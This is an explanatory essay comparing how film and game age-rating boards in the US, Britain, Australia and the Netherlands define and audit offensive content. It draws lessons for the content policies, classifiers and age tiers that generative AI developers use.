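# What media age-rating boards teach about setting and auditing offensiveness standards for generative AI

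## What do age-rating boards do, and what has that to do with generative AI?

A rating board gives films, television programmes or games an age rating, a label with the youngest age for which the board judges the work suitable or not harmful. It usually adds a content descriptor, a short phrase or symbol giving the reason for the rating, such as violence or sex. Governments set up some boards and the entertainment industry runs others.

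Australia's Classification Board (2025), for example, rated *A Minecraft Movie*, a film based on the video game, PG (for parental guidance), with the descriptor "Mild fantasy violence and coarse language, some scenes may scare young children". A low rating doesn't mean the board recommends a film for children. It gave its lowest rating, G, to *Mithde*, an Indian romance with nothing stronger than very mild violence, but noted that children may not enjoy it. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), which govern American film ratings, limit the descriptor to content strong enough to earn the rating. A film rated R for "sexual content" may therefore also contain violence, as long as the violence would fit the milder PG-13.

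Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Its developers also have to decide how much violence or sex is acceptable, and for which users, and then apply that decision consistently across an enormous number of requests. Some have borrowed the boards' vocabulary. Meta, for example, has said that PG-13 guides what its AI offers teenagers. The boards have decades of practice at this, and researchers have studied some of the results. How much of that experience helps an AI developer depends on what exactly the boards do.

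### Rating and censorship

A rater labels a work without changing it, whereas a censor bans it or orders cuts. Several of today's rating systems grew out of censorship. The Australian board began in 1917 as the Commonwealth Film Censorship Board, and a new law moved it from censorship to classification only in 1995. *Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of the Dutch rating institute, traces a similar path. From 1926 a national commission of officials examined films before release, for adults as well as children. The government ended the examination for adults in 1977 and kept a smaller body to protect minors. In the United States, the film industry restrained itself from 1930 to 1968 through the Hays Code, a list of what was morally acceptable on screen, while some states ran their own censorship. Graves, who chaired the body that issues the present US ratings,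 describes them in *Celebrating 50 Years of Movie Ratings* as the replacement for that code.

The two activities still overlap in places. Australia has a Refused Classification category, and nobody may legally sell a work that falls into it. The board rarely uses it. In 2024–25 it refused none of 396 cinema films, three of 236 films for sale or hire and one of 119 games. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has legal powers to rate works and sometimes to cut or reject them. Even a board without such powers can affect what ends up on screen. American producers may submit several versions of a film before they accept a rating, and a producer who wants a PG-13 but is offered an R has a reason to trim the film.

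Age ratings for children range from advice to legal restrictions. Australia's M (mature) rating is advice, while the next category up, MA 15+, restricts access by law. Dutch criminal law forbids cinemas to admit a fifteen-year-old to a film rated 16. American cinemas turn unaccompanied children away from R-rated films under a voluntary scheme.

### Who runs the boards

Australia's Classification Board is a state body established by statute, but it makes its decisions independently of the government. The Governor-General appoints its members on a minister's recommendation, and by law the membership should be broadly representative of the community. Recent members include a fine-art valuer and a former cinema manager. The board applies a national code agreed by federal, state and territory ministers, together with more detailed guidelines.

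The state sets the standard, but companies and their software do most of the rating. In 2024–25 the board had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members, plus some temporary help, and made 821 classification decisions, while industry made 404,831. Of industry's decisions, 394,619 came from one software tool for online and mobile games, and the rest came from streaming companies' tools and from trained individuals whom the government accredits. The law treats the tools' decisions as the board's own, and the board can revoke and replace them.

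The film industry runs the American film rating system. The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) is a division of the Motion Picture Association, the large studios' trade body, which founded the system with the cinema owners' association. CARA calls it a "voluntary, industry-led alternative to government censorship". Producers' fees support it. To limit the studios' influence, the rules exclude the associations' members from decisions on individual films and require raters to be parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry. Raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join. Most stay anonymous so that neither producers nor the public can pressure them.

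This system is also only partly voluntary. Members of the association must submit the films they release in American cinemas, but an outside producer may decline the rating and release the film unrated. Raters are to choose the rating that would best reflect the opinion of most American parents. This makes each rating a claim about public opinion, with the advantage that researchers can test it by asking parents.

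In the Dutch system, Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), the industry does the rating under public supervision. At broadcasters, film distributors and other companies, trained employees called coders answer a detailed questionnaire about what a film or programme contains. Software, rather than the coder, then works out the age rating from the answers. The scheme now has seven age labels, from "all ages" to 18, and seven content pictograms, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing guide dutch audiovisual classification system*.

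NICAM, an institute the industry founded in 1999, trains the coders, checks samples of their work and handles complaints. The Dutch Media Authority, a public regulator, supervises NICAM, and the government pays half of its budget. Broadcasters established in the Netherlands have to join. In *Inbreng rondetafelgesprek Jongeren en sociale media*, a submission to the Dutch parliament, NICAM's director, van Stormbroek (2025), describes it as the legally recognised institute for protecting minors from harmful images, which makes it sound more public than its origins in the industry.

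Mulder and colleagues found that the parties disagreed on whether this was self-regulation or regulation shared with the state. They settled on "conditioned self-regulation", in which the industry writes and enforces the rules within conditions that the government sets. They also saw that this arrangement can create conflicts of interest because, except for its independent chair, NICAM's governing board consists of industry representatives. In 2018, for example, NICAM began a trial that let broadcasters show programmes rated 16 from eight in the evening instead of ten, and the companies on the board stood to gain if the trial went well.

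Several other bodies matter for the comparison with AI. The BBFC's *What We Do* describes it as an independent, not-for-profit regulator of film and video, founded in 1912. Three systems deal with games:

- The ESRB (Entertainment Software Rating Board) is the American industry's own body.
- PEGI (Pan European Game Information) has covered much of Europe since 2003, and NICAM took on classification work for it from the start.
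- The USK (Unterhaltungssoftware Selbstkontrolle) is the German body, in which representatives of the state youth authorities take part in the decisions.

### What limits a generative model's output

No board reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The response the user receives depends on several layers of control that work in quite different ways.

The developer starts with a content policy, which states in writing what its model may produce, for whom and in what context. The policy might permit graphic violence in fiction for adults and forbid sexual content involving minors in any context. It is the nearest equivalent to a rating board's criteria, the written conditions that determine a work's age category.

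Writing the policy down does not change the model, so the developer must then train the model to follow it. A language model first learns to continue text from a vast collection of writing, much of it unpleasant. The developer then trains it further on examples of better and worse answers. People, or another model, compare candidate answers against the policy, and training makes the preferred kind more likely but does not guarantee it. The same request can produce different answers on different occasions, and a user who rewords a request can sometimes get an answer that the plain version would not have produced.

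For that reason developers often add policy classifiers, which are separate models that check whether a text or image breaks the written policy. One classifier can check the user's request before the main model answers, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. A classifier typically produces a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden material but also more material that the policy allows.

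Age tiers are versions of the content policy for different age groups. They work only as well as the developer can tell how old each user is. The developer may rely on a birth date the user typed in, an identity document or a guess based on how the person uses the system.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks for a horror story and gets a torture scene far too gruesome for the age group. The policy for teenagers may not have covered torture in fiction. Or it may have covered it, but training had not made the model follow the policy reliably, and the classifier's score fell just under the threshold. Or the system may have mistaken the user for an adult, while everything else worked as the developer intended. These failures need different repairs but can produce the same story, so an outside auditor would need more than the output to find out which layer had failed.

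These layers also differ in kind from a rating. A developer who trains a model to refuse to write the torture scene is acting more like a censor than a rater, because the reader never gets the scene. Age tiers are closer to what the boards do, because adults can still get the story.

### The problem they share

Despite that difference, boards and developers both face the practical difficulty of getting many judges to apply one vague standard to many items in a way that outsiders can check. Australian law requires raters to consider, among other things, "the standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults", and reasonable adults could disagree about what those are. In the Netherlands, a few hundred coders at competing companies produced 8,092 classifications in 2018. At an AI developer, classifiers, the people who label training examples and, in effect,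 the model itself all apply the standard, and they apply it to far more items than any board has handled.

The Classification Board's *2025/26 Corporate Plan on a Page* lists inconsistent self-classification by industry and misalignment with community expectations among the key risks. These are separate failures, the first of reliability and the second of validity.

A rating system is reliable if different raters, or the same rater on another day, give the same item the same rating. It is valid if the rating measures what it is meant to measure. A system can be reliable without being valid. Ten raters who rated films purely by counting swear words would agree almost perfectly, but their ratings would be nearly useless to parents who cared mostly about violence. If raters instead scatter widely around the right answer, their average may be sound, but that is little help to a parent, who sees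 a single rating for a single film.

The Dutch built both ideas into Kijkwijzer from the start. Mulder and colleagues judge reliability largely by whether coders' classifications match the reference rating that NICAM's own experts give the same work. This measures agreement with the experts, not between coders, since two coders could match the experts equally often but make mistakes on different films. They treat validity as a property of the questionnaire, whose questions must lead to the intended age ratings and pick up possible harm to minors. The distinction is useful for AI because a developer should retrain a classifier that misapplies a good policy, but retraining won't fix a bad policy that the classifier applies faithfully.

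Validity is the harder of the two to establish, because the ratings have to be compared with something outside the system, and the right comparison depends on the ground for the rating. Boards use at least three grounds: harm, which is injury to the viewer, such as lasting fear in a small child; offence, which is an affront to accepted norms; and suitability, which is fitness for an age group. Swearing may offend a grandparent without injuring anybody, and documentary footage of a massacre could badly frighten a seven-year-old while offending few adults. Checking a rating for harm requires evidence about effects on children. Checking it for offence requires finding out what people object to, and parents are the natural people to ask about suitability.

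Kijkwijzer claims to rate only possible harm and expressly excludes suitability and quality. CARA rates suitability as most parents see it. The Australian board's principles include both protecting minors from material likely to harm or disturb them and protecting the community from offensive material that people did not ask for.

None of the three fits its description exactly. Kijkwijzer has pictograms for coarse language and discrimination, which are less obviously harmful to viewers than frightening content is, and the Dutch Media Act also provides for works generally considered unsuitable for under-sixteens. The American definition of a G film depends on whether anything in it would offend parents. A system that rates for both harm and offence is harder to validate, because a rating that looks wrong as a measure of harm may be right as a measure of offence.

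AI developers mix harm and offence too, and they also restrict content because it could endanger people other than the user, a reason that comes up less often for the boards. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, may neither harm nor offend the person who reads them, but they put others in danger. The Australian board has a similar concern about depictions that condone or incite violence, but raters mostly consider the person watching.

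## How do boards define violence, sexual content and offence?

Every rating board has to turn words like "violent" and "offensive" into criteria that a rater can apply to a particular film. Some criteria are rules, which depend on a fact anyone can count or observe, such as how often a character swears. Others are standards, which require the rater's judgment, such as whether a fight is mild. An outsider can easily check a rule by repeating the count or observation, but a rule doesn't account for who is speaking or why. A standard can, but two careful raters may apply it differently, and an auditor has to judge the film again.

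The BBFC, Australia's Classification Board, CARA and Kijkwijzer all use both kinds of criterion, but in very different proportions.

### Counting words and judging impact

CARA has the best-known rule. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, a film that uses "one of the harsher sexually-derived words" once as an expletive, for example when a character shouts in pain, initially needs at least a PG-13. A second use, or a single use in a sexual context, requires an R.

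Even this rule needs some judgment, because CARA doesn't list the words and a rater has to decide whether a particular use is sexual. The raters can also override the count and give the film a PG-13 if two-thirds of them, in a special vote, think most American parents would find that rating appropriate, whether because of the situation, the way a character says the words or the fact that they are easy to miss. An ordinary rating takes only a simple majority of at least five raters, according to NBC Los Angeles, which quotes CARA's chair, Kelly McMahon. On a panel of five, three raters can settle an ordinary rating, but four must agree to allow a second expletive in a PG-13 film.

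CARA initially requires at least a PG-13 for any drug use and for more than brief nudity. It has no such rule for violence. Counting violent acts would make little sense, since a slapstick comedy may contain far more blows than a film about a murder.

Australia starts from a standard. The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012* (2012) rank content by its impact on the viewer:

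| Category | Impact |
|---|---|
| G | Very mild |
| PG | Mild |
| M | Moderate |
| MA 15+ | Strong |
| R 18+ | High |
| Refused Classification | Very high |

Raters apply this scale to six elements: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. The Classification Board publishes the results as a grid. For the 2012 film *The Sapphires*, the grid lists themes, violence, language and sex at PG level, drug use as very mild, and no nudity. The film as a whole is PG. Raters also have to consider the combined effect of the elements, so a film with several elements near the top of one category could in principle be rated in the next one up.

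The guidelines list features that tend to raise a scene's impact, including close-ups, slow motion, realism, length and repetition. Talking about something generally has less impact than showing it. But the guidelines don't define "mild" or "moderate". They refer raters to the *Macquarie Dictionary* for words outside their short list of terms, and a dictionary definition won't help much in deciding, for example, how much blood counts as moderate.

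Neville Stevens, who reviewed the system for the government, called the scale "inherently subjective" in the Department of Infrastructure's *Report on the review of Australian classification regulation* (2020). He thought it relied heavily on the board for consistent interpretation, and recommended more detailed guidelines because industry was taking over more of the rating. His recommendation seems right. A few board members who watch films together can develop a shared sense of "moderate" without writing it down, but employees of competing companies can't learn it from one another. A software tool also needs somebody to turn it into questions or examples.

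In the Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025), consultants similarly warned that ambiguous language leaves room for bias. The Classification Board (2026) replied that the existing standards were broadly fit for purpose, although it also wanted clearer definitions. Commercial broadcasters already use a more detailed text. Their response to the same review, Free TV Australia's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2026), describes it as highly consistent with the national guidelines but more specific about particular subjects and types of programme. The broadcasters wrote that text themselves, so they are not neutral, but Stevens had also presented it as the better model for industry raters.

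### Context in the British guidelines

The BBFC's current guidelines, in force since May 2024, form a grid of issues, such as violence, sex, language and discrimination, against age categories. Each cell describes what the board will usually accept for that issue in that category. The main categories are U (universal), PG, 12A, 15 and 18. Children under twelve can see a 12A film at the cinema if an adult accompanies them, and the equivalent category for home viewing is 12.

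Four general factors can move a work up or down the grid, whatever the issue:

- Context covers the setting, the purpose of a scene and what the audience expects from that kind of work.
- Theme is the subject itself, since some subjects are hard to treat in a way that suits young children.
- Tone is the overall feeling, such as whether a film is bleak or reassuring.
- Impact is how strongly the whole affects the viewer, which can exceed what any single shot would suggest.

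The BBFC's rating of *The Color Purple*, a musical about a Black woman who survives years of abuse, shows how much these factors can matter. The board rated it 12A in January 2024, although a list of its contents, including domestic abuse, discrimination and references to sexual violence, might suggest a 15. The BBFC's *A Guide to Sexual Violence* explains that the film clearly criticises the abusers and places relations between men and women in their historical setting, that the songs keep the tone from becoming too bleak, and that the heroine grows in strength and pride. These reasons depend on judgement rather than anything a rater could count, and a critic could accept them all and still think the film unsuitable for an eleven-year-old.

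### Violence and sex at each age

At 12A the BBFC allows moderate violence that doesn't dwell on detail. The film shouldn't emphasise injuries or blood, though an occasional gory moment is allowed if the context justifies it. At 15 the violence may be strong, but it shouldn't dwell on the infliction of pain, and the board is unlikely to accept the goriest images or strong sadistic violence. At 18 the board's principle is that adults may choose their own entertainment, and it intervenes mainly where material is illegal or risks causing harm.

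Ratings for violence depend heavily on whether a film "dwells" on detail. A killing that would be allowed at 12A can be rated 15 if the camera stays on the wound. The BBFC's *A Guide to Violence* lists realism, frequency and context as further factors. It also explains that the board rarely allows domestic abuse at U or PG because realistic violence may affect children more when it happens where they ought to feel safe, such as at home or school.

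Other systems also consider realism. A booklet on age labels by the Flemish public broadcaster VRT (2024) gives the example of the cartoon cat Tom, who comes out of a drainpipe, his body shaped like a long tube, and keeps walking. Neither the violence nor the injury is realistic. Under CARA's wording for PG-13, violence should generally not be "both realistic and extreme or persistent". A realistic fight can stay within PG-13 if it is short and restrained. In principle, an extreme fight that doesn't look real, such as one between superheroes, can too.

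The Australian guidelines define sexual content by how openly a film presents it. At PG, sexual activity should be "mild and discreetly implied". The guidelines drop "mild" at M and "discreetly" at MA 15+, where a film may simply imply the activity. At R 18+, actors may simulate sex realistically, while real sex belongs in X 18+, a separate category for sexually explicit films. The guidelines describe the boundary between R 18+ and X 18+ as "simulation, yes – the real thing, no", which is close to a rule and takes far less judgment to apply than "discreetly".

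The BBFC sets similar limits on sexual content. Sexual activity should be brief and discreet at 12A, while a film rated 15 may portray it, usually without strong detail. The BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines are here* (2024) adds that scenes with nudity, sexual detail or unusual length are now more likely to get a 15 than a 12A. The board accepts some sexual references at 15 as long as they aren't pornographic. CARA concentrates more on nudity, which may be brief at PG and longer at PG-13 but should generally not be sexual until R.

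Standards for sex may also be applied unfairly. The Australian consultants reported that scenes between people other than a man and a woman often counted automatically as higher impact. The Classification Board answered that it applies the guidelines consistently whichever communities a film represents. The wording of the guidelines isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because a rater who is less used to seeing two men kiss could honestly find the scene less "mild". Settling it would require comparing the ratings of paired scenes that differ only in who takes part.

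### What counts as offensive

In the Australian Government's *National Classification Code* (2013), the "reasonable adults" test is decisive mainly at the top of the rating scale. A film must be refused classification if it deals with sex, drugs, crime, cruelty or violence in a way that offends reasonable adults' standards so badly that it should not be classified. A film must also be refused if it depicts children in a way that is likely to offend a reasonable adult. Offence to a reasonable adult is also part of the definition of the X 18+ category.

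Below that level, the code classifies films by suitability. An R 18+ film is unsuitable for minors, and an MA 15+ film is unsuitable for people under fifteen. The board can't recommend an M film to people under fifteen, and it can't recommend a PG film to them without a parent's guidance. A rater choosing between PG and M still has to consider what reasonable adults accept, but is deciding whether a fourteen-year-old should see the film rather than whether it would outrage an adult.

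The film guidelines also set a high threshold for offence. They define "offensive" material as causing "outrage or extreme disgust", and they acknowledge that some R 18+ films may offend sections of the adult community, so objections from some adults are not enough to ban a film. The test is still vague, and people have good reason to contest a ban. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), in *The current scope of RC content*, notes that a number of refusals have been litigated.

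Kijkwijzer tries to avoid arguments about offence by rating only possible harm. It says parents' preferences and standards are too diverse for it to judge content or quality. It can therefore label a serious documentary "all ages" even though a small child would find it far too complicated. In a brochure, NICAM also says it does not judge "good taste". CARA faces equally diverse parents but uses the majority's opinion as its criterion.

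One advantage of rating for harm is that researchers can study harm. According to Kijkwijzer, experts on media and young people drew up its questionnaire using research on harmful effects, while also considering what parents wanted. But its ratings aren't completely separate from taste. Kijkwijzer (2014) states that the system must adapt to changing social mores and values as well as to new science. If the system measured only harm, changing mores should matter only where they changed what harms children.

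Kijkwijzer's discrimination pictogram raises the same difficulty. A Kijkwijzer factsheet describes the possible harm as children coming to see discrimination as normal. Research could in principle test this claim about effects. But the harm differs from a nightmare because it may fall on a child's classmates rather than on the child who learns that racism is normal. Deciding what counts as discrimination also involves social judgment, as when NICAM extended the criterion to misogyny (*Expansion of the Kijkwijzer classification system*, 2007).

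Australia has been debating the same choice. The consultants proposed relying more on evidence of harm and less on morality. The board supported a balance between the two in principle, but warned that relying on evidence of harm alone might give audiences less protection, including from very violent material. Presumably it had in mind content that most people want kept from children even though no study has shown that it harms them. A board that rated only for proven harm would have to allow such content, or define harm so broadly that it covered nearly everything people dislike.

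### Slurs, insults and fixed limits

The BBFC judges discriminatory language largely by whether the work endorses or condemns it. According to the BBFC's *A Guide to Discrimination*, the board is unlikely to accept such language at U unless the work clearly disapproves of it. At 12A, the work as a whole must not endorse discrimination, and aggressive discriminatory language is unlikely to pass unless the work clearly condemns it. At 15, a work may contain racist or homophobic themes and language, but the work as a whole still must not endorse them. The board may also accept a term at a lower age rating when members of the group it once insulted have reclaimed it and use it to describe themselves.

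This approach lets raters distinguish a film about racism from a racist film, which a list of banned words can't do. But it also requires them to interpret the film. Satire is a problem because raters, like other viewers, may miss the joke and mistake it for an endorsement.

The BBFC treats some other insults differently. In 2024 it decided that terms with misogynistic or sexual connotations, such as "bitch" and "whore", would get at least a 12A "regardless of context", though context can still raise the rating further. This rule is simple to apply and audit, but taken literally, it would give a 12A to a dog-breeding documentary that uses "bitch" to mean a female dog. The BBFC surely wouldn't do that, so somebody still has to decide what a word means in its setting.

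The British rule sets a floor, whereas CARA's expletive count sets a rating that a special vote can lower. Australia bans some content outright at certain ratings, so sexual violence can't appear in a G or PG film, however carefully the director handles it. These boards seem to use fixed limits where they are fairly sure that context shouldn't matter, and leave the rest to judgment. This can work well, but only if the board sets limits on the right things. CARA's rules have a detailed provision for sexual expletives but none for racial slurs, which raters have to consider under the general headings of "language" and "mature themes".

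### One scene under four sets of criteria

Suppose a drama set in the 1850s shows a landowner stabbing a farm worker. The camera stays on the landowner's face, the attack lasts ten seconds and a little blood appears on his sleeve. As he strikes, he shouts one racial slur. The rest of the film is mild, and it clearly presents him as a villain. The film is invented, so the ratings below are estimates based on the boards' criteria.

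| System | Likely rating | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| BBFC | 12A | Moderate violence; dwell on detail; clearly condemned |
| Australia | M | Moderate impact; aggressive language; infrequent; justified by context |
| CARA | PG-13 | Realistic; extreme or persistent; most American parents |
| Kijkwijzer | Probably 12 | Harmful; the highest age among the subjects |

The slur matters most at the BBFC. An off-screen killing is well within 12A, but a slur shouted during it is aggressive, so the 12A depends on the film clearly condemning the landowner. If the film were ambiguous about him, a 15 would be more likely. If it endorsed his racism, it would fail the test at both 12A and 15. The historical setting helps explain why he uses the word, but it wouldn't excuse a film that seemed to endorse his views.

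In Australia, a rater has to decide whether to treat the slur as a theme or as language. The guidelines list racism under "themes", alongside subjects such as suicide and family breakdown, but Stevens saw value in adding racist language to the language element. The scene would probably be rated M either way. As a theme, it has a moderate sense of threat, which M permits if the context justifies it. As language, the slur is aggressive but infrequent, which M also permits. For a PG, the rater would have to find the killing and the slur together no more than mild. That seems hard to justify, though another rater could reasonably disagree because the scene lasts ten seconds and shows hardly any blood.

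CARA's raters would find the stabbing realistic but neither extreme nor persistent, which keeps it within PG-13. No counting rule applies to the slur, but it could still affect the rating, because raters might think most parents would want a strong caution about it, or even regard it as the "hard language" that CARA associates with an R. Under CARA's rules, the theme of racism can't raise the film above PG-13 by itself. The historical setting has no special status in CARA's criteria, so it matters only as far as parents would think it does.

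A Kijkwijzer coder answers separate questions about the scene's violence, fear and discrimination. Each subject produces an age, and the highest becomes the rating. The estimate of 12 is the least certain of the four because it depends on the coder's detailed answers, but it fits the remark in VRT's booklet that fear normally leads to a rating no higher than 12 and only exceptionally leads to 16 by itself. The film's artistic seriousness doesn't lower its rating, because Kijkwijzer doesn't judge quality. The film's condemnation of the landowner could matter, though for a different reason than in Britain, because a villain whom everybody despises is less likely to make racism look normal to a child.

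If the camera lingered on the wound for a minute, the scene would probably move up to 15 in Britain, MA 15+ in Australia and R in the United States, because all three boards' criteria refer to detail or intensity. The systems would diverge further if the director kept the original stabbing but replaced the slur with two sexual expletives. CARA's rule on repeated expletives would require an R, a higher rating than the scene received for the killing and the racial slur, unless two-thirds of the raters voted otherwise. An Australian rater could still choose M, which allows strong coarse language if it is infrequent and the context justifies it, and the BBFC could still consider a 12A after looking at who says the words and how.

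## How is a rating decided, and who corrects a wrong one?

Someone has to watch the film with the stabbing before any criterion can be applied to it. At CARA, a group of parents watches the film and votes on the rating. At Kijkwijzer, a coder describes what the film contains, and software sets the age rating. Game publishers mostly describe their own products, and a board checks the description, sometimes only after release. Mistakes occur at different points in these procedures, and the boards differ even more in who may ask for a correction.

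### Parents in a screening room

CARA's raters watch a film together, with at least one senior rater present. As soon as it ends, before any discussion, each rater fills in a ballot with the rating they think most parents would choose. The senior rater announces the result and leads a discussion about what drove the votes and how strongly people feel. The raters then decide the rating by simple majority, and each writes a final ballot listing the content that requires it. The descriptor comes from those lists. The chair breaks ties, according to *G is for Golden* (2018), the MPAA's report for the system's fiftieth anniversary.

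The silent first ballot is a good idea because it records five separate opinions before a persuasive rater can sway the others. CARA could use these ballots to measure how often its raters agree, and whether discussion tends to push ratings up or down. Outsiders can't, because the Motion Picture Association's rules keep every ballot confidential.

The board has eight to thirteen raters, who see two or three films a day. Ordinary raters serve for up to seven years and must leave sooner if all their children have turned 21. The chair and the senior raters may stay longer. Graves recruited raters at parent-teacher meetings, doctors' offices and hair salons. Her raters in 2018 came from six states and included a chiropractor and a former telephone-company employee. Raters must live in Los Angeles while they serve.

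They also watch far more films than other parents do, which could blunt their reactions. CARA recognises this risk in one case, when a producer submits several versions of the same film. The chair may then space out the screenings to avoid "diminished sensitivity to the content". Raters' sensitivity could presumably also diminish over seven years of daily screenings.

A small panel also gives only a rough estimate of what most parents think. Suppose 60% of American parents would give a film an R and 40% would give it a PG-13. If CARA picked five parents at random and each voted for his or her own preference, PG-13 would win about 32% of the time. With nine parents, it would still win about 27% of the time. Raters are supposed to vote for the majority's view instead of their own, which can reduce these errors if they know what the majority thinks. The chair therefore has to train them in the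 standards that most parents apply and review those standards with them periodically.

The German games board, the USK, also relies on a panel, but a game can take forty hours to finish and its content depends on what the player does. A tester therefore plays the game through and presents it to a committee of independent youth-protection experts and a permanent representative of the state youth authorities. The experts recommend an age, which the representative can accept or object to. The tester doesn't vote but still has a lot of influence, because the committee can't easily weigh a scene the tester missed or left out.

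### Sixty questions and a maximum

The Kijkwijzer questionnaire has sixty questions. The coder reports content and never chooses an age, and the software takes the highest of the ages for the separate subjects:

rating = max(violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and alcohol, coarse language)

This division of labour is useful because the coder works for the company that wants to show the film. A coder whose employer wants a 12 can't simply decide that the film feels like a 12. An experienced coder will probably learn which answers lead to a 12, but would have to give a false answer about what is on the screen to get an undeserved one. NICAM can check that answer against the film, whereas a lenient overall opinion would be much harder to prove wrong.

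The effect of taking the maximum is easiest to see with three invented films, none of which contains discrimination or coarse language:

| Film | Violence | Fear | Sex | Drugs and alcohol | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | All ages | All ages | All ages | 12 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | All ages | All ages | 16 | All ages | 16 |

The calculation does not add together the ratings for different subjects. Film B has everything that earned film A its 12, plus frightening scenes, sex and drug use that would each have earned a 12 alone, but it still gets a 12. Film C gets a 16 for its sex scenes, although it is otherwise suitable for small children.

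This is reasonable if the subjects do harm separately, because a child old enough to cope with the violence, the fear and the sex in a film can then cope with the whole film. It is less reasonable if the subjects make each other worse. A rape scene isn't just a fight plus a sex scene, and a child who is already frightened may take the violence harder. Australian raters are supposed to consider such combined effects, so they can catch a film like B, but nobody can reproduce their judgment from a form.

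Taking the maximum also affects which mistakes matter. Suppose four subjects in a film truly belong at 9, and the coder has a 5% chance of rating each one too strictly and a 5% chance of rating it too leniently. If the mistakes are independent, the film's rating comes out too high about 19% of the time, because one strict mistake is enough. It comes out too low only if all four answers are too lenient, which almost never happens. But in a film like C, the rating depends on the answers about sex, and one lenient mistake in them can lower it. A checker with little time should therefore look first at films whose rating depends on a single subject.

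Parents see less than the coder recorded. Kijkwijzer shows at most three pictograms, and only for the subjects that reached the highest age. Film B has four subjects at 12, so Kijkwijzer has to leave one out, presumably drugs, which comes last in its fixed order of pictograms. Parents can look up the full result in a public database.

### Publishers who describe their own games

Under PEGI, the European games system, the publisher declares what its game contains, and this determines a provisional age rating. The system's two administrators, NICAM and Britain's Games Rating Authority, then check it against the game. *Horen, zien en verkrijgen* (Gosselt, van Hoof and colleagues, 2008), an evaluation of Kijkwijzer and PEGI for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, found that PEGI owed much of its reach to the console makers. Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony refused to license a game unless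 its publisher joined PEGI, and their consoles accounted for over 95% of commercial game sales.

App stores receive too many products for administrators to check each one before release. Many stores use the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a system shared by several national and regional boards. A developer fills in one questionnaire, and software immediately produces a separate rating for each participating board according to that board's criteria. The boards check some apps afterwards and can change a rating. The IARC tool produced most of the Australian decisions counted earlier. Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided* describes such tools as using "logic rules and algorithms". The software relies only on the developer's answers, so a developer who forgets to mention simulated gambling can get a wrong rating from every board at once.

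### Appeals at CARA

A producer who dislikes the rating that CARA offers can appeal to a separate Appeals Board, or cut the film and resubmit it at no extra charge. Most of the board's members come from the industry. Each studio in the association may name three representatives, and up to eight cinema companies may name three each. Independent producers also have seats, and up to four outside organisations that know what parents think may be represented too. CARA therefore keeps studios and cinema owners out of the original decision but lets them judge it on appeal. Members can't hear an appeal in which their own company has an interest, but they may well have films of their own that would benefit from a milder standard.

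The board watches the film, and each side gets fifteen minutes to argue and ten to reply. Neither side may mention the film's expected earnings or its ratings abroad. Both may compare the film with others CARA has rated, but board members are warned that parents' values may have changed since those ratings. The board overturns the rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that rating.

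Producers rarely appeal a rating. From 1968 to September 2018, CARA rated 29,791 films. Producers appealed 428 of those ratings, or 1.4%, and won 165 of the appeals. CARA (2024) reported that there are usually fewer than five appeals a year, out of 500 to 600 films, and announced that the appeals board had upheld the R for Kevin Smith's *The 4:30 Movie*. In 2023, it announced that the board had overturned the R for *Asteroid City*.

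The number of appeals understates how often producers disagree with their ratings, because a producer can often get the rating he wants by trimming a scene, which requires no fee and no two-thirds vote. MPAA takes the low number as a sign that the great majority of ratings are uncontroversial, and many surely are. But 39% of the appeals succeeded despite the demanding test, so mistakes were common among the ratings that producers chose to appeal.

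Appeals can also correct only ratings that are too strict, because only the producer or distributor may appeal, and only for the next milder rating. Commercial pressure favors milder ratings too, at least at the top of the scale. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) explains that a film rated NC-17, which bars everyone aged 17 and under, generally can't advertise on television before 10 p.m., and that some cinemas are reluctant to show it.

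A parent who finds a rating too mild can write to CARA, and the senior raters answer, but the rules provide no way to raise the rating. An appeal must finish at least two weeks before release. After release, CARA can rate a different version of the film but can't replace the original's rating. In 2010 the director of *Blue Valentine* praised the system for reversing its decision on his film, which he hadn't changed. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, attacked the reversal but had no right to appeal it.

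### Complaints in the Netherlands

The Dutch system lets anyone complain, and a complaint can raise a rating. NICAM's staff first check whether the coder applied the rules correctly. If not, they usually ask the company to change the rating or the broadcast time within three working days. If the company doesn't, or if the violation is serious or repeated, the case goes to a Complaints Committee whose members may not work in the industry. A company gets a warning the first time the committee upholds a case against it in five years, and a fine the next time. Fines are generally €250 to €1,000 but can reach €75,000. The committee can also recommend expelling the company, or shame it by publishing the ruling, but it did neither from 2015 to 2018. Either side can appeal the committee's ruling to a separate body, which hears one to three cases a year.

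Mulder and colleagues give the figures for those four years:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings issued | 5,285 | 5,764 | 6,113 | 8,092 |
| Complaints about ratings | 276 | 212 | 197 | 251 |
| Ratings changed after complaints | 30 | 28 | 14 | 29 |
| Share of ratings changed | 0.57% | 0.49% | 0.23% | 0.36% |
| Fines | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

NICAM also checks a random selection of ratings itself, and these checks found a much higher error rate than the complaints suggested, so the small number of corrections doesn't show that more than 99% of the ratings were right. In 2018 the checks found that 7% of cinema ratings, 11% of video-on-demand ratings and 14% of television ratings were wrong. Even if only 7% of all that year's ratings were wrong, that would be about 570, and complaints led to the correction of 29, or about one in twenty. These figures are rough, because the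 percentages come without sample sizes or any indication of how serious the errors were, but the gap between errors and corrections is too wide to be explained by those omissions.

In 2015 the checks found a third of video-on-demand ratings wrong, and NICAM received no complaints about them. Television programmes drew 170 complaints that year, but far more people probably saw them. The number of complaints depends on how many people watch and whether they notice the rating, know they can complain and think it worth the trouble. Presumably hardly anyone complains when a rating is too strict.

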